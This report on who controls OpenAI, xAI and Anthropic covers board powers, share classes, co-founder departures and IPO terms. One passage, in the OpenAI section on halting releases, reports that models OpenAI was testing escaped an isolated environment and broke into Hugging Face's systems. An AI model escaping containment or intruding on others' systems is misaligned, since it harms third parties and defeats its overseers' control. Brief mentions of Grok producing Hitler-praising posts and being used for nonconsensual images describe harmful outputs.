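The dismissal and its reversal started OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors had seen four people nearly destroy the company without consulting them. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that an ordinary public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit gave out grants. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, objected. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

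The result was a compromise in October 2025, under which the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the foundation's stake at closing as 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors had the remaining 47%. The foundation also gained the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

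The foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them, so its control of the board does not depend on its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the foundation's own board can decide to give up this stock. The company also needs the foundation's approval to issue more Class N stock or change the company's stated mission.

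Other shareholders did gain some power. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring. If every ordinary share has one vote, they would find this hard to do against the foundation's wishes. Together they held 74% of the shares at closing, so nine-tenths of their votes would have to be in favor, and they could not reach two-thirds without Microsoft. The foundation would also choose the replacements.

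A greater weakness is that the same people sit on both boards. At closing, seven of the foundation's eight directors were also directors of the company. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The old board did try to in 2023, but its failure tends to support his view. The agreements required a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

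### The power to halt a release

Kolter's committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. But by default, the chief executive or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee must intervene to block a release.

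Kolter testified in Musk's trial that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and met no resistance, as Not For Private Gain (2026) reported. Its requests for more information also caused delays on other occasions. These examples are modest, and the models involved and the length of the delays are not public. They still count against the view that the nonprofit's powers exist only on paper.

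The committee's power to halt a release is less useful against dangers that arise earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI was using the models only internally, so there was no release to halt. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee knew about the earlier warning signs or had any dedicated staff to look for them.

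### Whether the board could dismiss Altman now

The legal power to dismiss the chief executive is about as strong as it was in 2023, but it now works through two boards.

| | November 2023 | After the October 2025 restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The nonprofit's board | The company's board |
| Votes needed if everyone attends | 4 of 6 | 4 of 7 at closing |
| Who can remove those directors | Only the nonprofit's board | The foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders within limits |
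| What staff own | Stakes with capped returns | Ordinary shares |
| OpenAI's approximate value | $86 billion | $500 billion at closing, $852 billion by June 2026 |

If the company's directors refused to dismiss Altman, a majority of the foundation's board could replace them. The agreement with California requires advance notice of a change of control or mission, but not of a new chief executive. But the boards' membership has changed more than the rules. Of the directors who serve on both boards, only D'Angelo joined before Altman's return, and none is a senior researcher like Sutskever who could bring evidence from inside the company.

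In practice, dismissing Altman would probably be harder now, at least without clear proof of serious misconduct. Staff and investors have much more to lose than in 2023, and another large share sale is pending. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) described it as needing enormous amounts of capital. An unexplained dismissal could delay that funding, and after an IPO investors' reaction would show in the share price within minutes, as it did at Nvidia.

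The current directors have some advantages over those of 2023. Several have run or advised large companies, and they know what went wrong last time. They could line up a successor, brief Microsoft and explain their reasons to staff before acting. But they would have to tell more people in advance, and Altman would probably hear of it, as Sculley heard of Jobs's plan at Apple.

An IPO could also put pressure on the foundation's powers. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that many investors would be surprised to learn that a nonprofit controls OpenAI's board, and urged the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until the company fully discloses the risks. Disclosure would not itself weaken the foundation, because under the present agreements only its own directors could give up its control, but investors who dislike the arrangement could offer less for the shares.

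## xAI: eleven co-founders leave and one remains

Elon Musk's co-founders at OpenAI refused to give him control in 2017. When he started xAI in 2023, he recruited eleven co-founders, and all of them had reportedly left by the end of March 2026. No public boardroom fight or shareholder vote preceded any of the exits.

### Who left, and why

Most of the eleven were researchers or engineers from Google (including its DeepMind laboratory), Microsoft or OpenAI. Jimmy Ba had co-written the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training AI models. Ross Nordeen had managed technical programmes for Tesla's Autopilot team.

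The table's main sources are Nolan's *X-odus* (2026), The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) and Kay's *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* (2026). Grok is xAI's family of AI models, and Macrohard is its project to build AI agents that can do office work.

| Co-founder | Role | Left | Reason in these accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
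| Kyle Kosic | Oversaw infrastructure | By June 2024 | Returned to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Researcher, formerly at Google | February 2025 | None given |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | Researcher, formerly at Microsoft | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu | Led the reasoning team | 9 or 10 February 2026 | None given, but xAI had narrowed his role |
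| Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Reported tension over model performance; xAI had narrowed his role |
| Toby Pohlen | Led Macrohard | By mid-March 2026 | None given |
| Zihang Dai | Worked on Grok's coding tools | By mid-March 2026 | None given |
| Guodong Zhang | Led coding and image generation | 12 March 2026 | None given |
| Manuel Kroiss | Led pretraining, the first main stage of training a model | Late March 2026 | None given |
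| Ross Nordeen | Musk's operational deputy | 27 March 2026 | None given, but he abruptly lost access to company systems |

Kosic left for another employer, Babuschkin for a new business, and Yang for health reasons, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Musk forced them out. Wu and Ba announced their own departures, but an executive who resigns just after their role is reduced may be leaving under pressure, which would make the departure an ouster.

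Nordeen's exit looks most like a dismissal. Kay reports that he also disappeared from a group chat with Musk and hundreds of engineers, and that the departure surprised some insiders. One former colleague had expected him to "go down with the ship". But companies often cut off access when someone resigns, and The Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years* describes his exit as a resignation. There is too little evidence to classify the other five.

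xAI lost eleven of its twelve co-founders in less than three years. Founders often leave young companies, but these departures were fast. OpenAI took almost nine years to lose eight of its eleven founders.

### Musk's explanation

Musk presented the exits as part of a planned reorganisation. At a staff meeting in February, he said some people suit the early stages of a company better than later ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, 2026). On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his departure, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). He said Tesla had gone through something similar. In another post, he appeared to suggest that he had fired some of the co-founders.

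Some evidence supports this account. Musk was unhappy with the progress of Macrohard and Grok's image generator, and he conceded that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Starting in February, xAI cut dozens of staff from the Macrohard and image teams and brought in engineers from Tesla and SpaceX to help run the company.

But the rebuilding cannot explain every exit. Kosic left almost two years before it, and a planned reorganisation would not normally leave a company so short of people. Pohlen left only weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, which then reportedly paused. Musk also apologised publicly to talented applicants whom xAI had turned down and said he was reviewing old applications again. Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* quotes the technology site TechCrunch's view that his comments seemed "designed to control the narrative". At least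 three of the engineers who left around the same time were starting something together.

The sale to SpaceX may also have prompted some departures. Seven of the eleven co-founders still worked at xAI when SpaceX bought it on 2 February 2026, and all seven left within eight weeks. Any xAI stock they held had just become stock in a company that was about to go public, so they may have had less financial reason to stay. Vahid Kazemi, a researcher who quit just before the purchase, complained of 12-hour days and argued that a small AI company could grow faster than a trillion-dollar space company. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert, told Kay that founders who leave at such a time either are cashing out or have lost faith in the management, though both could be true.

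### From separate company to a division of SpaceX

xAI stopped being an independent company in two steps. On 28 March 2025 it acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controlled. SpaceX then bought the combined company with its own stock, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI is now a subsidiary, SpaceX disclosed, and belongs to an "AI segment" that includes Grok, X and the company's AI data centres. Anyone who wanted to take control of Grok would therefore need control of SpaceX.

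The purchase also reduced the voting power of any co-founder's shares. For example, a 1% stake in xAI, worth $2.5 billion at the deal price, would have become 0.2% of the combined company. If that stake consisted of ordinary SpaceX shares, it would have carried about 0.04% of the votes after the IPO.

Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI in January 2026, and Tesla shareholders are suing Musk for breach of fiduciary duty. They argue that he in effect directed their company's money into his own private venture.

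SpaceX went public on 12 June at $135 a share and raised $75 billion, Asianet Newsable reported. The banks that ran the offering then bought all the extra shares available to them, according to SpaceX, which brought the total to about $86 billion. Before the sale, Fortune (2026) calculated that more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds were already committed, mostly to repaying debt and buying radio spectrum.

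### Musk's votes at SpaceX

Musk has about 82% of the votes at SpaceX, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This includes 1.3 billion restricted super-voting shares, which he can already vote but earns only by meeting performance and other conditions. Without them, he would have about 78% of the votes. His economic stake also depends on whether these shares are counted. Based on the share counts in the prospectus, he has about 46% of the stock with them and 40% without them. Fortune (2026) gives a figure of 42%.

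Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect most of the board. Removing Musk as chief executive, chairman or director also requires a majority of the Class B votes. He holds more than 90% of that class, so his removal would be "effectively a self-vote", Wang and Binnie wrote for Reuters.

These rules would protect Musk even if he parted with most of his stock. If other holders kept their Class B shares, he could retain a majority of all votes with about 12% of SpaceX's stock. With less than 4%, he would lose that majority but could still choose most of the board and block his own removal, because he would only have to outvote the few other Class B holders. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities, so the board could not dilute his share of the class by selling to outsiders.

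Shareholders would also find it hard to challenge Musk in court. The Council of Institutional Investors objected to bylaws that ban class actions and send nearly all shareholder disputes to a Texas business court or to arbitration. A shareholder who wants to sue directors on the company's behalf must own at least 3% of it, which would have cost about $53 billion at the offering price. Meta shareholders, by contrast, were able to sue over both of that company's plans for non-voting shares. Meta dropped the first plan in 2017, shortly before trial, and has put the 2026 plan on hold while the second case continues. The law professor Ann Lipton argued that Musk was removing the three strongest powers shareholders have over a chief executive, starting with their votes, according to *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026).

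SpaceX's charter lets Musk own and run businesses that compete with the company, which gives him more freedom than an ordinary chief executive might have. Macrohard has already become a joint project with Tesla. So even a shareholder with real influence at SpaceX might have no say over some of Musk's future AI work.

### "Co-founder" as a title

The xAI co-founders probably never had enough votes to block Musk. News accounts of their departures do not give the size of their shareholdings or mention any board seats or vetoes. SpaceX's prospectus does not list any of them among its directors, its named executives or the holders of more than 5% of a share class. However, this shows only that they had no such position at SpaceX after the purchase, and is weak evidence of what rights they had earlier at xAI.

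SpaceX's accounting provides better evidence of who controlled xAI. It treated both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control", which normally means that the same person held more than half the votes on both sides. Musk therefore almost certainly controlled xAI by March 2025, when nine of the eleven co-founders still worked there. They may have had a contractual veto over particular decisions, but no one is reported to have used one. It is less clear who held the votes in 2023 and 2024.

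Reporters did not use the title of co-founder consistently. When Kosic left in 2024, Mathews (2024) reported it under the headline *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left*, while Nolan, writing for the same magazine in 2026, counted him as a co-founder. The title gave the researchers public credit and may have helped Musk recruit them, but it did not give them votes. A founding team of twelve can look like shared control even when one member can dismiss the rest.

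### Did the departures remove a restraint on Musk?

Musk may already have controlled xAI before the co-founders left. He arranged its sale to SpaceX while seven of them still worked there, and nothing public suggests that he needed their consent. If so, their departures did not change who made the decisions.

Alternatively, the co-founders may have been able to restrain Musk because he needed their expertise. Paul Nary, who studies mergers at the University of Pennsylvania, told Kay that the AI talent at the top of xAI was probably its most valuable part. If so, Musk had reason to listen to their objections, since he could not easily replace them. Ba's exit matters most here because he led safety work as well as research. The engineers who came from Tesla and SpaceX already worked for Musk, and may have been less willing to refuse him or less able to judge which requests were dangerous.

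There is little evidence that the co-founders used this influence to stop anything. In the summer of 2025, xAI had to change Grok after it wrote posts praising Hitler. Late that year, people used Grok to generate sexual images of others without their consent, and xAI was slow to block this. Eight of the eleven co-founders were still at the company. They may have privately argued for stronger safeguards or prevented worse failures, but their presence did not prevent these two.

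The co-founders also had little bargaining power because they left over about 21 months and made no joint public demand. Musk could absorb the loss of one or two senior people at a time. OpenAI's staff had succeeded in 2023 by threatening to leave all at once. A similar threat by all eleven xAI co-founders in 2023 or 2024 might have forced Musk to negotiate, though he could still have dismissed them.

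Musk almost certainly had formal control of xAI before most of the co-founders left. Their departures removed some of the people who could have caused him problems if he ignored their advice. It is unclear how much that mattered, because the public evidence shows what xAI lost when they left but not what they had persuaded Musk to do or not do.

Elson doubted that any gain in power could make up for the loss of talent, and SpaceX warned investors that leadership turnover could disrupt its AI business. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) reported that by May 2026 SpaceX was renting out part of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, to Anthropic, which Musk had called "evil" less than three months earlier. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that the contract was worth $1.25 billion a month. Some observers took the deal as a sign that Musk was giving up on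 competing at the frontier. SpaceX said it was selling unused capacity and still planned to train its next model, Grok-5. It had also lost $4.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it had reason to want the money even if it wasn't short of researchers.

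## Anthropic: seven founders share one controlling vote

Despite their title, xAI's co-founders apparently lacked the votes to stop Musk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has a written arrangement that gives seven of its co-founders joint control. Together they hold a single share with more votes than all the others combined, and none of them can vote it alone.

The seven founders are chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (the president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. They left OpenAI in 2020, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Ya Libnan's republication of a Reuters report. All seven were still at the company when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

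The founders had no extra votes before the IPO, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They also owned little of the company. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* reports that each has about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, which means each founder owns about 1.4% and the seven together about 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake slightly higher, at about 2%, which is still one of the smallest in recent decades for a founder taking a company public as chief executive.

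The founders therefore needed other shareholders' consent to take control. Anthropic asked for it in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its IPO prospectus, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of shares.

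| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | The Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
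| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so its number of votes rises whenever Anthropic issues more Class A stock. With 10 billion Class A shares, the founders' share would carry about 10.04 billion votes, and if Anthropic then sold another 5 billion, it would carry about 15.06 billion. A founder with ordinary super-voting shares can still lose a majority through dilution, because each of those shares carries a fixed number of votes.

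The founders' control also barely depends on how much stock they own. Lichtenberg reports that each of them could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say over the Class F share. Together, the seven would then own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the votes. Zuckerberg, by contrast, loses votes at Meta whenever he sells or gives away super-voting shares.

For now, the founders have more than 50.1% of the vote because they also vote their own Class A shares. These make up at least a tenth of that class, which brings the founders' total to 55% or more when all seven agree.

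### How the seven decide

The Founder LLC votes as a majority of its seven members choose, so any four of them can direct the share's vote, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

Those four could win a general shareholder vote without anyone else. If the other three opposed the four's candidate for director, they would lose by about 53% to 47% even if they voted their own Class A shares against the candidate and persuaded every other investor to do the same, because the four would add their own Class A votes to the 50.1%. In most companies, a founder outvoted by colleagues can seek investors' support, but at Anthropic only support from other members of the group can change the result.

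Investors get a real say only if the founders fail to reach a majority. In that case, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If Class A holders split 60% to 40% in favour of a proposal, the founders' 50.1% would split into about 30% for and 20% against. The overall result would also be 60% to 40%, the same as without the special share.

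Seven people who all vote yes or no cannot tie, but they could deadlock if one abstained or if they split three ways over candidates for a board seat. A deadlock is more likely with an even number of members. Popular AI describes the rule as a majority of the "continuing founders", so the number of votes needed falls as members leave. The table assumes that everyone votes and that nobody has replaced the members who left.

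| Members | Votes needed | Can a yes-or-no vote tie? | Other members the two Amodeis would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | Yes, 3 to 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | No | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, 2 to 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | No | 0 |

The Amodeis, a brother and sister who run the company together, are the most obvious bloc, though they may not always agree. They need two more votes while the group has seven members, but none if it shrinks to three. So two people could eventually control the share, although one person could not under this rule.

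When the number of members is even, half of them can block a decision and pass it to the Class A holders. Three founders out of six might do this deliberately if they expected investors to agree with them. Dario Amodei would have a small advantage in such a vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts filed with the prospectus include two irrevocable proxies that let him vote shares belonging to charities. If those are Class A shares, they hardly matter while the founders agree, but they would count towards the split of Class A votes that settles a deadlock.

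### The co-founder outside the group

Ben Mann helped develop GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021. He now co-leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm. A footnote in the prospectus describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder" but states that he is not a member of the Founder LLC and will have no part in deciding how it votes, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

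An Anthropic spokesperson said that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" and that his role had not changed. Neither remark explains why he is outside the group. Anthropic called him a co-founder in an announcement twelve days before the filing, but Dario Amodei said in 2024 that the company had seven co-founders, and a company video that December featured seven.

Mann's exclusion does not look like an ouster, since he kept his job and Anthropic was already counting seven founders about two years before the IPO. For years, being counted as a founder was mostly a matter of credit, but it now gives each of the seven an equal vote on how to use 50.1% of the shareholder votes. Mann does not have one. An eighth member would have made a four-to-four tie possible, though there is no evidence that this was the reason for leaving him out.

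### How the group could shrink

Ya Libnan reports that a founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Each departure leaves fewer people to share the vote.

The group would probably shrink most easily through resignations, since a founder who quit Anthropic would also lose their vote. Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes in the LLC, but as chief executive he directs the company's staff, including most of the other members. He could reduce a colleague's role until the colleague resigned, as may have happened to some of xAI's co-founders.

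Dismissal without cause is not on the reported list of events that end a founder's part in the vote. If the list is complete, a founder who refused to resign and was dismissed without cause could still help direct the controlling share. Founders under pressure to leave would then have a good reason to wait for dismissal, and dismissal would be less useful to a chief executive who wanted fewer people to share control.

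Removal for cause, which usually means serious misconduct such as fraud, could be more dangerous, depending on who decides what counts as cause. If the members themselves decided, four of the seven could expel the other three. Three of the remaining four could then expel one more, leaving three members, any two of whom would have a majority. If the board decided, directors chosen by the trust would have most of the votes, and a faction of founders could not expel its opponents without support from those directors. In either case, an expelled founder could argue in court that there was no real cause.

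Dina reports that the founders can also name successors in ranked order and keep the names confidential. The ranking presumably settles who takes over if the first choice is unwilling or unavailable. According to Ya Libnan, successors count towards the minimum number of members, so the group need not shrink when a founder dies or leaves.

Keeping successors confidential could discourage attempts to push people out, because a founder who drove out a rival would not know in advance whether the rival's closest ally would take the seat. But confidentiality also prevents investors and the public from knowing who might one day hold a seventh of the controlling vote. A successor might lack the experience that Anthropic gives as its reason for trusting the founders. A faction would also gain much less from expelling a founder for cause if that founder could still pass on the seat.

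### When the founders' share ends

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share expires once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Reuters adds that successors count toward the three and that a transition period follows. The 90 days would give the remaining members time to bring in a successor. Without this provision, the last surviving member could have ended up with the whole 50.1%.

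The rule might take effect within a decade or so, or not for a very long time. OpenAI had three of its eleven founders left after almost nine years. If Anthropic's founders left at the same rate, about two of the seven would remain nine years from now, few enough to end the share. But all seven have stayed for more than five years, and successors could keep the group going after they leave.

Public investors would not gain control if the share ended. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect a majority of the board, because its Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

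KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also become staggered, with directors serving three-year terms in three groups of similar size (two, two and three on a board of seven). Public shareholders could compete for only the three seats that the trust does not fill. If each group had one of those seats, shareholders could replace one director a year. Staggered boards were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now hold annual elections. Anthropic would be adopting a staggered board just when investors would otherwise become more powerful.

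### The trust and the board

The trust exists to provide oversight by people with no financial interest in Anthropic. It has five seats, of which four had occupants at the time of the filing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
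- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October 2026

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees. The trust fills four of the seven board seats. Holders of Class F and Class A shares together fill the other three, so in practice the founders choose those three directors, two of whom are the Amodeis.

Investors used to fill the third seat. Just before the IPO, holders of preferred stock, the class that private investors usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The IPO therefore transferred control of that seat from investors to the founders, without reducing the number of seats that the trust fills.

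Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not filled his seat in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke any tie on the board unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have won a vote with the support of his sister and Razavi even if all three of the trust's directors opposed him. If the new charter keeps the tie-break, the trust will lose its majority whenever it leaves a seat empty.

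With a full board, the trust's four directors could dismiss the chief executive if they all agreed. If one of them sided with the three founder-elected directors, the dismissal would fail. The trust could then replace that director and try again. The founders cannot use the Class F share to block the replacement, because it carries no vote in elections for the trust's seats.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Rijo reports that the employees' Class E shares carry votes on a few protected matters, and that a holder who goes to work for a competitor loses them. Anthropic's staff therefore have some formal power over the company's governance, but they would lose it if they carried out a threat like the one OpenAI's staff made in 2023 to move to Microsoft.

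Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, and KSL reports that it is using the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. Such committees normally recommend board candidates, so she may influence who joins the board, although the trust has the final say over its own four seats.

### Who can do what, and who releases a model

| | Can do alone | Needs someone else to |
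|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven founders | Fill three board seats and decide general shareholder votes | Remove the trust's directors or dismiss the chief executive |
| The trust | Elect and remove four directors | Dismiss the chief executive, which its directors must do |
| A majority of the board | Appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and overrule his decisions | Change who sits on the trust |
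| The chief executive | Direct staff day to day | Cast the founders' share or choose directors |
| Other Class A holders | Nothing, while the founders have a majority for one side | Elect a director or pass a proposal |

Whether to release a new model is the decision that matters most to people outside the company, and the prospectus does not make clear who decides. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such questions.

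Ordinary company law applies where there is no specific rule. Executives and staff decide how to train and release Claude, under the board's supervision. So Dario Amodei, or someone he authorises, can normally approve a release unless the directors intervene. The other founders have no veto as members of the LLC, because shareholders do not decide on releases. Any influence they have over a release comes from their jobs, their board seats or their standing with Dario Amodei.

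According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in the prospectus that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise and replace directors, but replacing directors is slow if a release is days away. The company must notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but that rule does not appear to cover ordinary releases.

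The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had chosen both as directors. At OpenAI, by contrast, the foundation's safety committee has explicit written authority to halt a release. A majority of Anthropic's directors could also order a halt, but they would first have to learn of the danger and agree that it justified one.

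### Anthropic's case for the structure

Anthropic argues that its founders need protection from investors because it may have to make decisions that cost money. It warned in the prospectus that some of its choices may conflict with its financial interests, even over the long term. As examples of restraint, it cited limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and choosing not to develop image or video generators, which could have been profitable. It describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

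These examples support the claim that the founders sometimes put other goals ahead of revenue. They are weaker evidence that the founders needed 50.1% of the votes, since Anthropic made those choices before the Class F share existed. But Anthropic was private then, and public shareholders might be less patient. They could have tried to elect different directors to the seats the trust did not control.

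The founders have also pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic stock to charitable causes. KSL reported an expected valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which would make each founder's stake worth roughly $21 billion and leave each with about $4 billion after the gifts. The pledge weakens the suspicion that they want control to get richer. It doesn't address the worry that they might want power for its own sake or trust their own judgment too much, because they can make the gifts without giving up the vote.

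Sharing the vote among seven people partly guards against reckless use, because four of them would have to agree. This is a stronger restraint than exists at Meta or SpaceX, where one person holds a majority of the votes. But it is weaker if the seven don't think independently, and they have worked closely together for years. Long friendships make a power struggle less likely, but they may also make people slower to oppose a colleague.

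The structure also protects the founders only from being outvoted. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand but, by Mowshowitz's count, has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its suppliers are among its main funders. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of cash for chip rent. Google and Amazon hold mainly non-voting stock, but Anthropic would still have to listen to a supplier whose money or chips it could not replace.

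### What the critics doubt

Anthropic warns public investors in its prospectus that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote, "regardless of how they vote". Wise objects that these investors must take the founders' suitability on faith. Anthropic disclosed their lack of voting power before selling the shares, so buyers could have refused or offered a lower price. People who use Claude or are affected by it had no such choice, and they have no vote either.

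Those people have to rely mainly on the trust, and critics question its independence. The founders helped select the first trustees, who then had a say in choosing later ones. Frazier thinks this could help preserve Anthropic's mission but also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the selection of five people for such a job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Turnover among the trustees offers some reassurance, since two of the four joined in 2026.

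Mowshowitz has a different objection, that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The membership in October supports him. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants on the trust, but the four trustees are known for their work in global health, national security, economics and physics. They could seek expert advice, and the fifth seat was still open, but without a specialist among them, they may find it hard to judge whether management is playing down a technical risk.

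Outsiders have also had trouble checking the arrangements. In early October loops complained that Anthropic had never published the agreement that governs the trust. Anthropic published it less than three weeks later, along with the founders' agreement, as an exhibit to the prospectus. Anthropic has also started to publish a yearly account of how well it serves its stated purpose. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The company assesses itself in the report, but the trustees write a closing commentary, where they can publicly disagree each year.

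The trust has also never faced a serious test. There is no publicly known case of it removing a director, or of its directors overruling Dario Amodei on something he cared about. OpenAI's old board also had clear legal authority, but its dismissal of Sam Altman lasted four days. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, they would probably face similar pressure from staff and investors. They would also face six other founders with a majority of the general shareholder votes, who might be able to overrule the trust if the employees joined them. The trust would be much more likely to prevail if some of the founders agreed with it.

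## How often founders lose control

Apple, Facebook, Uber and OpenAI are a poor guide to how often founders lose control, because they became famous for their size and their fights. Very few start-ups get that big. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, by Ewens and Marx, cites research on more than 22,000 venture-backed start-ups founded between 1987 and 2008. Three-quarters ended up worth nothing, and only 0.39% reached a sale or listing worth $500 million or more.

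Famous cases show how founders lose control, but counting them would not show how often it happens, because they overrepresent open conflict and well-known companies. A founder who quietly hands over to a hired manager rarely makes the news, and neither does a board that dismisses the founder of an obscure company.

### How long founders stay in charge

The best-known figures come from Wasserman's *The founder's dilemma* (2008), an article based on his Harvard Business School research on 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the start-ups were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter still had the job when their company went public. By his count, four in five of those who gave up the job were forced out.

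*Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?* (Broughman and Fried, 2020) uses a much larger sample of 18,000 start-ups. For a random selection of those that went public, it examines who was in control at the IPO and three years later.

| | At the IPO | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| A founder is chief executive | 41% | 21% |
| A founder is chief executive, and the founders together have at least 30% of the votes | 7% | 2.5% |

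Broughman and Fried's 41% is well above Wasserman's figure of less than a quarter. The two studies cover different periods and samples, and Wasserman's 212 start-ups probably included few that went public, so Broughman and Fried are the better source on founders at the IPO.

They also estimated that a founder raising a first round of venture capital had a 0.4% chance of later having real control of a listed company for three years. The chance is so low partly because most start-ups never go public.

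The fall from 41% to 21% overstates how many founders were forced out. The draft describes the founders who had gone as no longer running "a public firm", which includes those whose companies had been acquired. A founder who wanted to sell is therefore counted the same way as one whose board dismissed her.

### The choice between wealth and control

Wasserman argues that founders often lose control because they seldom have all the money, experienced managers and useful contacts their company needs, and the people who can provide these want shares and board seats in return. A founder who accepts can build a more valuable company but may lose control of it, while one who refuses is more likely to stay in charge of a smaller company. Wasserman describes this as a choice between being "rich" and being "king".

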